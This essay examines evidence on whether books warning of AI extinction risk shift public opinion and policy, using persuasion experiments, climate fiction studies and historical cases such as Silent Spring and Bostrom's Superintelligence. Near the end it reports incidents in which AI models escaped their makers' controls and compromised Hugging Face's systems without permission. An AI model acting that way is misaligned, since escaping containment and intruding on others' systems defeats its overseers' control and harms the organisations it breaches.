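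A second comparison is with the first-year students of 2008, who were at the same stage of life as those of 2007 but had never received the book. They averaged 4.62 on the combined score, against 5.41 for the 2007 first-years. But opinion on campus was also shifting for other reasons, as the 2008 first-years were more committed to the environmental movement than the 2007 first-years who had received Pollan's book. Together, the comparisons make it likely that the book and the events around it changed minds at first, and that most of the change was gone within a year.

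### Shorter works and random assignment

Random assignment avoids the problem of self-selection, because chance decides who reads which text. *Environmental Literature as Persuasion* (Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson and colleagues, 2020) used it to test the effects of fiction about climate change. *Does Climate Fiction (and Filmmaking) Work?* (Weber, 2024) reports that the study divided more than 2,000 Americans into three groups. One group read a story by Paolo Bacigalupi set in a drought-ridden future. Another read a story by Helen Simpson in which passengers on a present-day flight argue about global warming. The control group read a story by David Foster Wallace unrelated to the environment.

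Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test* reports an experiment on people from the "Concerned" and "Cautious" groups, two of the six into which Yale researchers sort Americans by their views on global warming. The experiment did not try to convert committed sceptics. Both climate stories made readers more worried about harm to themselves and to future generations, and more likely to expect droughts, poverty and refugees. The effects were small to medium, and when the researchers questioned the same people a month later, they could no longer distinguish the effects from zero.

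Schneider-Mayerson argues in *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?* that this result is probably a lower limit, because a novel takes far longer to read than a short story and people outside an experiment meet the same message repeatedly in newspapers, films and conversation. Both points are reasonable, but the Pennsylvania students had a whole book and a programme of events, and most of the effect on them still disappeared. Length may therefore slow the fading without preventing it. The point about repetition is stronger, but repetition also makes the book's own contribution harder to isolate.

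Other studies of stories fit this pattern. *Climate Fiction, Real Impact* tested one climate-themed episode of the television drama *Madam Secretary* and found shifts in belief that declined over time but often lasted seven to ten days. According to Wrenn's *The Social Psychology of Veganism*, a 2018 study by Malecki and colleagues found that stories about animal welfare changed Polish and Italian high school students' attitudes for about a week. The students were no more willing to donate to charity afterwards.

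These works are mostly fiction, while the AI books are arguments. Readers may remember the reasons in an argument long after their feelings about the book have worn off, and Pollan's factual claims did stay with his readers longer than their interest in organic food. But none of these studies compared an argument with a story on the same subject, so it is a guess that arguments have longer-lasting effects.

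### The nearest evidence on AI

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what an audience at Harvard thought at the beginning and end of an event on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at the university, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models are easier to make safe because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

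Before and after the event, people answered the same anonymous questions on their phones. The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if the companies proceed largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven bands, from under 5 per cent to above 95 per cent, and the researchers used the middle of each band to calculate averages. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match the before and after answers of 89 of them.

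Of those 89, 29 moved to a higher band, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 stayed where they were. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose more, from 50 to 70 per cent, but with bands this wide it can only move in large jumps. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 per cent.

People who said they had known little about the subject moved most:

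| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing about it before. Two people account for the whole fall among self-described experts, so the fall is weak evidence that experts become less worried, and somewhat better evidence that people who know the arguments well don't become more worried when they hear them again.

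Even the pattern among newcomers should be interpreted cautiously, because Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just heard several new arguments might conclude in hindsight that they had known very little. This could explain part of the link between knowing little and changing one's views a lot.

There was also no control group, so we don't know how a similar audience would have answered the second survey after an hour on another subject, or after a talk by someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated. The paper acknowledges that people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even anonymously. Forty people answered only the first survey. If Soares had failed to persuade those who left or lost interest, the matched group's results overstate how persuasive he was.

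The audience was far from typical, too. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent and an average of 16.2 per cent. Their question did not include the assumption that companies would be unimpeded, which accounts for some of the difference, but people who attend an evening talk with this title are likely to be worried already. The second survey took place the same evening, so it doesn't show whether any change lasted a month, by which time the climate stories had no measurable effect. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the paper, so someone with less at stake should repeat the work. Finally, the surveys measured responses to a talk rather than a book. Reading takes longer and can go deeper, but readers can't question the author and may stop early.

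At least some people who heard the argument at the event, along with objections to it, left with a higher estimate than they came with, and very few left with a lower one. This is modest evidence against the view that the bluntest warnings mainly drive their audience away, at least when the audience chose to come.

### News items in 2022 and 2023

An earlier set of studies surveyed people who had not chosen the subject. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that wants the public to know more about threats to humanity's survival, paid participants to read one article or watch one video about the danger from AI. The first round, in December 2022, included 500 Americans and Dutch people, with 50 in each survey. The group's *Paper Summary* reports that their average estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent.

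That is almost the same rise, in points, as at Harvard, from a much lower starting level. But the studies share most of the Harvard study's faults: they had no control group, they asked the second set of questions immediately, and an organisation that hoped for a particular result ran them. Someone who sees a warning about AI between two identical questions about AI can easily guess what the researchers expect. The first study cites earlier research to suggest that about half of such effects persist, but it did not check whether its own did.

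In April 2023 Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven items, and asked participants whether they trusted the outlet. More than 80 per cent of those who saw items from *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time* had some trust in the source, compared with 55 and 62 per cent for two items from Fox News. To measure awareness, the group asked people to list likely causes of human extinction before and after seeing an item, and counted those who added AI or ranked it higher. That share was 52 per cent for *The Economist* and about 30 per cent for the Fox News items. Across both rounds, increases in awareness were generally larger for outlets that people trusted more.

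The group's own results show why this is weak evidence that trust matters. Two of the items came from *Time*. Yudkowsky's essay, which Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors cite as an example of panic, raised the average extinction estimate by 11 points, the most of any item. The other, by Barten and Yampolskiy, raised it by about 4, among the least. Since the outlet was the same, something else must explain the difference, perhaps the writing or the particular fifty people who read each piece. The Fox News video raised the estimate about as much as the item from *The Economist*, although Fox News was trusted less. Because every outlet carried different material, the group could not separate the effect of trust from the effect of content. Experiments on trusted messengers that keep the words the same are better evidence.

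These results are now dated. In the December round, only about 7 per cent of participants named AI as a possible cause of extinction before they were shown anything. By April the figure was about 12 per cent. The second round had no Dutch participants, which may explain part of the rise, but the group suggests that the surge in press coverage related to ChatGPT's release was responsible. If people new to the subject are the easiest to persuade, as they appeared to be in the Harvard figures, each new wave of publicity reduces the number of such readers a later book can reach.

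These percentages are also easy to overinterpret. People can give or revise an estimate of extinction risk with little effort, and a higher estimate does not necessarily make the issue more salient to them.

### Who picks up the book

When nobody assigns the reading, politics affects which books people choose. In 2017, Feng Shi and colleagues examined millions of online book purchases to see which science books people bought along with political ones. A science book counts as "red" if buyers of conservative political books also tend to buy it, and "blue" if buyers of liberal ones do. Liberals and conservatives were similarly interested in science but bought different science books, according to a summary in *Demographic Confounding Causes Extreme Instances of Lifestyle Politics on Facebook* (2022). Liberals preferred basic science and conservatives preferred applied science. The red books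 also tended to cover a narrower range than the blue ones and to sit at the edge of the co-purchase network, while the blue ones sat nearer its centre.

*Millions of Co-purchases and Reviews Reveal the Spread of Polarization* (2022) reports that, by one measure from the same study, the division was almost three times as great for scientific books as for non-scientific ones. Purchases don't show why people chose the books they did. Age, education and occupation differ between the parties' supporters, and any of these could lead people to buy different books even if politics played no part in their choice. Either way, an author with no party allegiance isn't guaranteed readers from both parties.

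Shi and colleagues did not study books on AI risk, whose readers could lean left, right or neither way. Climate fiction shows how lopsided a readership can be. In a survey of 161 people who had read such novels, Schneider-Mayerson found them younger, more liberal and more concerned about the climate than people who had not. He thinks this is partly because the blurbs reveal the subject and the author's assumptions, which puts sceptics off. One exception was Bacigalupi's violent thriller *The Water Knife*, which seemed to attract more moderates and conservatives. Some readers also drew a lesson from it that Bacigalupi did not intend. They finished it grateful for their own comforts, and even one who called himself very liberal feared what people without water might do to him.

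Temperament matters as well as politics. *Approaching Climate Change Through Fiction?* (2025) reports two experiments, with 157 and 506 people, on how interest in climate books varies with the way people cope with threats. People who habitually avoid threats were less interested in the books and had no preference between fiction and non-fiction, so putting the warning into a novel would not obviously interest them more. People low in avoidance preferred non-fiction. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is likely to put avoidant people off.

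Self-selection means that most of a book's readers are not newcomers to the subject, so it may persuade newcomers well and still have little effect on its average reader. At Harvard, the people whose views changed most had heard little about the danger, but only 16 of the 89 who came had previously heard little or nothing about it, while 42 had heard a great deal or called themselves experts.

### From readers to a whole country

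Suppose that 100,000 people read a book and that each of them raises their estimate of the danger by 6 points, the average change at Harvard. The United States has about 260 million adults. The average for all of them then changes by

100,000 × 6 ÷ 260,000,000 ≈ 0.002 points.

The number of readers here is illustrative, not a sales figure for any of these books, and would be a good result for most authors. In one week of early 2026, the titles ranked around fifteenth and sixteenth on the Publishers Weekly hardcover non-fiction list each sold roughly 4,000 copies. At that rate, a book would take about half a year to sell 100,000.

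Even on the generous assumption that a million readers each move 12 points, like the newcomers at Harvard, the national average rises by less than 0.05 points. An ordinary opinion poll, with a margin of error of two or three points, could not detect a change that small. The rise is smaller under less generous assumptions. Buyers don't always read what they buy, and even when a university asked its students to read a book, only about half read all or most of it. If the shift then fades as the Pennsylvania students' most durable beliefs did, between a quarter and a half of it remains after a year.

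By the same arithmetic, about 43 million people would have to move by 6 points for the national average to rise by one point. If 100,000 of them are readers, each reader would have to cause the same shift in more than 430 other people. Few people could do that by talking to friends, but a television presenter or a senator might. Any effect of a book on national opinion must therefore consist almost entirely of changes in the views of people who have not read it.

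An average across 260 million adults also gives a member of Congress the same weight as anyone else, although that member can call a hearing or sponsor a bill. In a fundraising appeal after the book came out, MIRI (2025) told its supporters that several members of Congress had said the book had a valuable effect on their thinking, but added that it was not yet clear how much of this would lead to action.

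## How a book reaches people who never read it

A book can influence people who never read it if someone else carries its message to them. In the usual account this takes four steps:

1. An opinion leader reads the book, or reads about it, and recommends it.
2. Journalists and broadcasters cover it, often because of who recommended it.
3. People who have seen only the coverage begin to talk about the subject.
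4. Officials respond with a speech, a hearing or a bill, which gives journalists something new to cover.

A senator who reads a book may act before the public has heard of it, and an opponent's attack may bring the book more coverage than any recommendation. People who pass on its message shorten it and sometimes get it wrong.

### Opinion leaders

The idea of opinion leaders comes from research on elections. Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet repeatedly interviewed voters in Erie County, Ohio, during the 1940 presidential campaign. They expected newspapers and radio to change many votes but found that these changed few. Voters mentioned political conversations more often than anything they had read or heard on the radio. The researchers suggested a *two-step flow*, in which ideas pass from the media to opinion leaders, then from those leaders to people who follow the news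 less closely.

Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld developed this idea in *Personal Influence* (1955). They interviewed about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, asked whose advice each had taken on shopping, fashion, films and public affairs, and then tried to trace the people the women named. They found opinion leaders at every level of society. A leader on fashion usually had no special influence on politics. Leaders paid more attention to media coverage of their own subject than their followers did.

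These leaders were mostly relatives, friends and neighbours. In this scheme, a television presenter who recommends a book to millions of strangers is closer to the media than to a neighbour, so her recommendation may still need viewers to pass it on to people they know. Ordinary people can also spread an author's ideas. Transformer describes a Baltimore video producer who knew nothing about AI until he came across Yudkowsky's 2023 essay in *Time*, and who now runs a non-profit that explains extinction risk to the public. His case also shows how little control an author has over what such people say. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, hired him and let him go about two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. He said he regretted the language.

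Later work casts doubt on how much the leaders matter. In *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* (2007), Duncan Watts and Peter Dodds simulated how opinions spread through networks of people. Under most of the conditions they tried, large cascades depended less on unusually influential people than on a critical mass of people who were easy to influence. In the earlier example of the five worried senators, the outcome also depended on how readily the next senator would follow. If Watts and Dodds are right, a campaign that collects famous supporters may achieve little until the wider public is ready to listen. But their results come from a computer model and depend on what they assumed about how people respond to one another.

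### What news coverage does

It is hard to tell whether coverage makes people talk about a subject, because journalists also cover whatever people are already talking about. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, solved this problem by randomly choosing when stories would run. They recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets, and 33 took part in the main experiment.

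For each trial, the researchers chose one of eleven broad policy areas, such as immigration, abortion or climate. Between two and five outlets agreed to publish articles on a particular subject within that area. The researchers then picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news and randomly chose one for the outlets to publish the articles. In the other week, the outlets behaved as usual. The researchers compared how many Twitter posts Americans wrote about the whole policy area in each week. They ran 35 trials between October 2014 and March 2016.

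On average, the outlets published about three extra articles per trial. Posts on the policy area rose by 19 per cent on the first day. Over the week, Americans wrote 13,166 more posts than they otherwise would have, or roughly 4,500 for each extra article. The increase equalled 63 per cent of a normal day's volume, or about 10 per cent of a normal week's. About 3,300 more people than usual posted on the first day, so the rise did not come only from a few enthusiasts. Democrats and Republicans responded about equally.

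The articles also shifted the balance of opinion in these posts by 2.3 percentage points towards the articles' view. King and colleagues point out that this shift could have come from people who already agreed posting more, rather than from anyone changing their mind. That would be enough for Soares's argument, since he thinks the main obstacle is that worried people keep quiet.

The effect declined through the week and was roughly zero by the sixth day. If a book launch worked the same way, it would produce a burst of discussion, and producing another would take something new, such as an interview, a prize or a hearing. The size of the effect for AI is uncertain because AI was not among the eleven areas, most of which were long-standing political subjects on which people already had opinions. The researchers also favoured quiet weeks, when a story has less competition. Larger outlets may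 have larger effects. After one *New York Times* report on fracking and drinking water, discussion of water quality rose by more than 300 per cent for a day, though that comparison was not randomised.

People can talk more about an issue without changing their opinions on it. In *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with Focus Online, a large German news site, each with between 3,200 and 4,300 participants. They compared the effects of accurate and false news on crime, the economy, the environment and gender equality. What people read strongly affected what they believed the facts to be, but had almost no effect on their political attitudes or the policies they favoured, at least in the short term.

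Coverage of an AI book might therefore teach people that companies are trying to build superintelligence, or that engineers do not fully understand the systems they make, without making them want a treaty. AI could differ from crime and the economy because fewer people have settled views on it. But these results make it unsafe to assume that people who learn about the danger will want governments to act.

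### Silent Spring

Books have sometimes preceded major changes in law, and Lovely hopes to repeat two of the best-known cases. Rachel Carson was a marine biologist who had worked for the US government and written a bestseller about the sea. *The New Yorker* printed long extracts from *Silent Spring*, her book on pesticides, in three issues in June 1962. On 29 August a reporter asked President Kennedy about the dangers of pesticides, and he replied that government departments were looking into them, particularly since Miss Carson's book. The book did not go on sale until 27 September, so its argument had reached Kennedy through the magazine extracts.

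Chemical companies had begun to fight back by then. Velsicol, which made two of the pesticides Carson criticised, threatened in August to sue her publisher. The industry's trade association reportedly spent about $250,000 on publicity against her, and Monsanto printed a parody about a country overrun by insects. On 3 April 1963, CBS television broadcast a programme that alternated between Carson's calm account and warnings from Robert White-Stevens, a chemist who spoke for the industry. An estimated 10 to 15 million people watched it, many times the number who had bought the book.

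Six weeks later, on 15 May, the President's Science Advisory Committee published its report on pesticides. It recommended that the country aim to stop using the most persistent ones, and it credited Carson with making people aware of the danger. Senate hearings opened the next day, and she testified in June. In 1964 Congress closed a loophole that had let companies go on selling a pesticide after the government refused to register it. The larger changes came after Carson died that year. President Nixon set up the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970, and in 1972 the agency ended almost all remaining uses of the insecticide DDT in the United States.

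Many other factors contributed. In 1959 a scare over weedkiller had ruined the Thanksgiving cranberry market, and for years people had worried about radioactive fallout in milk. In July 1962, between the magazine extracts and the book, newspapers reported that a government scientist had kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, off the American market. Readers who had just learned about one harmful chemical were ready to hear about others. American use of DDT had also peaked in 1959, partly because insects were becoming resistant to it. By 1970 an oil spill off California and a burning river in Ohio had given politicians more recent reasons to act than a book published eight years earlier.

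These pressures were not enough to make a book succeed. A few months before *Silent Spring*, the radical writer Murray Bookchin published *Our Synthetic Environment* under a pen name. It also warned about pesticides, but few people noticed. Carson was already famous, wrote more vividly, kept to one main subject and had the support of *The New Yorker*. Any of these could explain the difference, but the comparison suggests that her book had an effect that the mood of 1962 would not have produced alone.

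The industry's attack probably enlarged Carson's audience, and it gave CBS a conflict to film. But it can't explain the start of the official response, because Kennedy spoke before most of the campaign against her began. The text, helped by serialisation in The New Yorker and good timing, seems to have mattered more than her opponents' reaction.

### Unsafe at Any Speed

The opposite is more likely for *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which came out on 30 November 1965. Ralph Nader, then a little-known lawyer of 31, argued in the book that car makers knowingly sold dangerous designs. The first chapter was about General Motors' Chevrolet Corvair.

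Politicians had taken up car safety before the book appeared. Senator Abraham Ribicoff, who had also chaired the hearings on pesticides, opened hearings on it in 1965, and Nader advised Ribicoff's staff without pay. That July, Senator Robert Kennedy pressed General Motors' executives on how little of the company's $1.7 billion annual profit went to safety research. About 47,000 Americans died on the roads that year. In January 1966 President Johnson promised a highway safety law.

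General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader. They followed him and questioned people who knew him about his politics and sex life. In early March, after reporters took up the story, the company admitted that it had ordered an investigation, which it described as a routine check on whether Nader had a stake in lawsuits over the Corvair. On 22 March its president, James Roche, apologised to him at a televised Senate hearing. The book became a bestseller only after that.

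Johnson's draft bill would have allowed, but not required, the government to set safety standards for new cars. Congress made the standards compulsory. Neither chamber recorded any votes against the bill. Johnson signed it and a companion law on road safety on 9 September 1966, less than ten months after the book came out.

Some law would probably have passed even without Nader's book. The scandal seems to have made the law stronger and sped it up, because it turned a technical argument about suspension and steering columns into a story about a giant company that spied on its critic. The book mattered partly because it provoked General Motors. Its influence also didn't depend on every claim in it being right. In 1972, government tests found that the early Corvair handled no worse than comparable cars of its time.

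People remember Carson and Nader because they succeeded, so their cases can't show how often such books succeed. Both also wrote about products already on sale and harm that people could see, such as dead birds and wrecked cars, whereas superintelligence does not exist yet. AI companies have also responded to warnings quite differently from the chemical and car makers. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). An author whose targets partly agree in public can't embarrass them as Roche was embarrassed. But when an industry admits the danger, officials have a reason to listen that they didn't have with Carson or Nader.

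### Superintelligence and the AI companies

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in July 2014 and quickly reached a few rich and well-connected readers. In August, Musk tweeted that it was worth reading and that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015 he gave $10 million through Tegmark's Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. In February, Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the topic. Bill Gates recommended the book in March. In December, Altman and Musk announced OpenAI.

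This sequence is the basis for the claim that a warning helped create the race it warned against. Transformer states that the book "partially motivated OpenAI's founding". It also quotes the AI researcher Daniel Filan, who said that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong. But the claim holds only if the book caused the founders' worry, the worry led them to start the company, and AI advanced faster as a result.

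Musk was worried about AI before the book came out. Mallaby told Mounk that Musk had been proclaiming his terror of AI since he first met Hassabis in 2012, and Musk had also opposed Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014, before the book was published. At most, Bostrom strengthened Musk's fear and gave him a respectable book to recommend. Altman's blog post is better evidence of direct influence, because he named the book and started the company within the year, though he too had been interested in AI since his student days.

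Fear was clearly among the motives, but so was rivalry. In a May 2015 email, later made public in a lawsuit, Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. A reader who accepted Bostrom's warning could reach that conclusion, but so could someone who only wanted to beat Google. In 2017 two other founders of OpenAI reminded Musk of his fear that Hassabis might use AI to set up a dictatorship, which was more a worry about who would control AI than about whether anyone could control it.

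Scientific ambition also drew people in. Mounk and Mallaby discussed AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's view that the thrill of discovery is hard to resist, even for people who fear what they may find. Mallaby thinks the founders are both excited and frightened by technology, like everyone else, but more so. If so, a safety mission may have helped them justify work they would have wanted to do anyway. It probably also helped with recruitment, because a young laboratory could not match Google's resources and needed another way to attract people.

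The strongest testimony for the claim concerns Yudkowsky rather than Bostrom. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind find funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was in a position to know, but he may also have enjoyed saying this about one of his fiercest critics, so the word "critical" deserves some caution.

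The hardest part to establish is whether AI advanced faster as a result. DeepMind already existed and had Google's money. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Meta and several Chinese companies, none of which began as safety projects, also built large models. OpenAI still plausibly hastened the race, since its release of ChatGPT in late 2022 pushed competitors to bring out products sooner than they had planned.

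There is good evidence that worry about AI was one reason for founding OpenAI and Anthropic, but only weak evidence that Bostrom's book was necessary for either. Some of the book's readers, including Musk, also paid for safety research. Now that the large companies exist, a new book is less likely to have the unintended effect of encouraging people to found AI companies, though worry about AI still leads some people to do so. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, left and set up Safe Superintelligence.

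### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies after a year

A year after publication, it is still unclear how many people have read Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In its December 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI mentioned the book's bestseller ranking and its places on best-of-the-year lists from Audible and *The New Yorker*, but gave no sales figure. The ranking included pre-orders, so it is consistent with a wide range of total sales. MIRI added that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned. That does not mean the book sold badly, since MIRI intended it to raise the alarm rather than make money.

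MIRI gives a much larger but vaguer figure for reach, saying that interviews and appearances by the two authors have received millions of views. A view may last a few seconds, and one fan can account for many. Even so, almost certainly more people have watched the authors than have read the book. Some interviewers were opinion leaders for particular audiences. Jon Bateman, who hosts a podcast at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy institute, told his listeners that the book was one of the most remarkable and important in years.

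MIRI also says that mainstream coverage of the AI industry now routinely mentions the possibility of a rogue superintelligence, and that its conversations with policymakers are more productive than they were a year earlier. It offers these as impressions and says it is too early to judge the book's impact with confidence. A commenter asked how MIRI could tell which of its projects had succeeded. One employee, speaking personally, called the book a "slam dunk" but did not describe any test of its success. In the same appeal, MIRI said it needed to hire someone to measure which of its messages were working.

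Public officials' mentions of the book are easier to check. By mid-January 2026, Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, had held up a copy at a congressional hearing. According to an informal transcript of the video, he recommended the book, complained that AI companies were not really focused on the issue it raises, and said the title tells it all. He mentioned it again on 14 June in a speech to graduates at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). His office published the speech as *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later* (2026).

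Some supporters took the hearing as proof that the book was working as intended. But Sherman had held much the same view for two decades:

- In 2005 he told an earlier class of UCLA graduates that engineers were about thirty years away from a self-aware computer far more intelligent than any human.
- Sherman (2007), in *Congressman Sherman Speech on Artificial Intelligence*, called "engineered intelligence", which included both computers and genetically altered animals, a more explosive issue than the spread of nuclear weapons. The published text bears the date 10 December 2007 and a note that he updated it in October 2013, so some of the wording may be later.
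- In 2008, by his own account, he held hearings on whether the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons could serve as a model for controlling such technologies.
- In May 2019 he repeated the warning to a House committee, as Sherman (2019), in *Statement for the Committee on Science, Space, & Technology*, records.

His 2007 speech suggests that the worry came from testimony to Congress, which reached him more than twenty years before Yudkowsky and Soares's book did. He cited a House hearing of April 2003 at which, he said, experts agreed that computers would surpass human intelligence in roughly 25 years.

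The congressman was already persuaded when he held up the book, but a bestseller with a blunt title may make it easier for a politician to raise a subject that used to sound eccentric. The gesture also brought him to the attention of possible allies. Several people in AI safety were surprised to learn that a congressman had been saying such things for so long, though some organisations had already been in contact with his office. The episode prompted one observer to have Anthropic's AI model Claude search for statements about AI by every member of Congress. The result, *What Washington Says About AGI* (2026), reports that Claude found nothing substantial from 151 of them, more than a quarter of the total.

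Sherman also changed the message, giving the graduates the book's title and its alarm but not its reasoning or its policy. He told them that, according to the authors, a self-aware AI would find humanity annoying and threatening and would dispatch it. Their argument requires only that an AI pursue goals for which people are in the way, not that it be self-aware or feel annoyed. The authors want a ban, but Sherman called a pause in research unlikely and promoted his bill to fund a separate system that would monitor an AI for signs of ambition or a survival instinct.

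The official proposal closest to the book's policy is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which they announced on 3 September 2026 and unveiled on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could face up to twenty years in prison. The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements. Transformer reports that Yudkowsky and Soares had met Sanders at MIRI's offices in February, so their ideas could have reached him directly.

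Sanders's office gave a different reason for the bill, citing recent incidents in which AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped their makers' controls or entered other organisations' computers without permission, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. WLRN reports that lawmakers faced further pressure by mid-September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned and said that AI could kill everyone within a decade. The idea of a ban also had other sources, including an October 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute that called for a prohibition on superintelligence and was signed by thousands of people.

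The AI incidents would explain why Sanders acted in September 2026 even if nobody had written the book. They explain less well why he chose a permanent ban on superintelligence, when other members of Congress responded to the same incidents with audits, emergency shutdown requirements and technical guidelines. His meeting with the authors and his long-standing hostility to large corporations may both have helped shape that choice. Nothing he or his office has said shows which mattered more. The bill has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress.

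## Whether the author's standing and neutrality matter

Republicans are less likely to support a bill if Bernie Sanders wrote it, whatever it says. People who want a respected, non-partisan author to warn about AI risk hope that an author's name can also make readers more receptive. Researchers test this by attributing identical text to different people and comparing what readers then believe.

Source credibility has two parts, expertise and trustworthiness, and a source can have one without the other. A tobacco company's chemist, for example, may be expert but not very trustworthy. Sometimes a source's name suggests both. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes an experiment in which Germans read an invented news article about superfoods. Those who believed it came from the website of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a serious newspaper, moved further towards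 the article's view than those who believed it came from the website of the tabloid *Bild*.

### The same words under different names

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave history students at Yale a booklet of four short articles on current disputes. Each article ended with the name of its supposed source, which the researchers varied while keeping the text the same. One article was about whether anyone could yet build an atomic-powered submarine. Some students saw it attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom about 94 per cent of the class had earlier rated trustworthy. Others saw it attributed to *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, which about 1 per cent had rated trustworthy.

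The students gave their opinions five days before reading, immediately afterwards and four weeks later, and 61 of them were present all three times. The researchers calculated the net change in opinion, which was the share of cases in which students moved towards an article's position minus the share in which they moved away. Immediately after reading, it was 23.0 per cent for trusted sources and 6.6 per cent for distrusted ones. Four weeks later the trusted sources had lost their advantage, with a net change of about 12 per cent against 14 per cent for distrusted ones.

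Students learned and remembered the same number of facts whichever name they saw. Hovland and Weiss concluded that distrust had stopped students from accepting what they read, and that this resistance faded faster than their memory of the content. The students' own opinions also affected their judgement. When they already agreed with an article and trusted its source, they called its conclusion justified 72 per cent of the time. The figure was 51 per cent when they agreed but distrusted the source, and 50 per cent when they trusted the source but had not agreed beforehand.

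The study had no neutral source for comparison, so it can't show whether Oppenheimer's name helped the article or *Pravda*'s hurt it. If most of the effect comes from distrust, an AI book by an author with no party allegiance avoids a penalty but gains little else.

Later experiments also found that credible sources were more persuasive at first and that this advantage shrank over time. *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) combined 53 data sets with 4,502 participants. Immediately after the message, people who received it from a credible source were 0.35 standard deviations more persuaded than those who received it from a source without credibility. About two weeks later, on average, the difference was 0.21. If the source made no difference, the typical person in the credible-source group would be more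 persuaded than 50 per cent of the other group. The figure was about 64 per cent at first and about 58 per cent later.

The effect was largest among people who had no opinion on the subject and did not know much about it:

| Audience | Effect immediately | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| No existing opinion, low or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No existing opinion, high knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
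| Existing opinion, low or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Existing opinion, high knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Someone who has never thought about superintelligence is therefore likely to rely heavily on who is speaking. As more people form opinions about AI, the author's name should matter less. These figures probably also overstate how much a campaign could gain by choosing its author well, because many of the experiments compared an admired source with a disreputable one, while a publisher usually chooses among authors who are all at least fairly respectable.

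### When the advantage lasts

The fading seems to depend on people forgetting to connect the message with the messenger. Kumkale and colleagues include a 1953 experiment by Herbert Kelman and Hovland, who reminded some participants three weeks later who had given the message. The credible source had an advantage of 0.75 standard deviations among those participants, but only 0.02 among the rest. Repeating the message may also preserve the advantage. In a 1971 experiment with 19 people in each group, it fell from 1.62 to 0.39 over four weeks when participants received a message once, but only from 1.38 to 1.29 when the message was repeated.

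An author who gives interviews for months both reminds people of the source and repeats the argument. Hovland and Weiss expected the source's effect not to fade at all when people think of the source whenever they think of the issue. People who follow AI closely probably think of Yudkowsky whenever they think of AI risk, so their trust or distrust of him may last. Someone who reads an extract from his book in *The Atlantic* may remember the argument but forget who made it.

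Psychologists have long disagreed about whether there is a *sleeper effect*, in which a message from a distrusted source becomes more persuasive over time. A 1973 review judged the effect too unreliable to be worth pursuing. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) found that it does occur, mainly when the arguments are strong and people learn about the source only after receiving them. A book is poorly suited to producing the effect because the author's name is on the cover. Someone who distrusts the author may also never open the book, a problem that Hovland and Weiss avoided by handing their booklets to a class.

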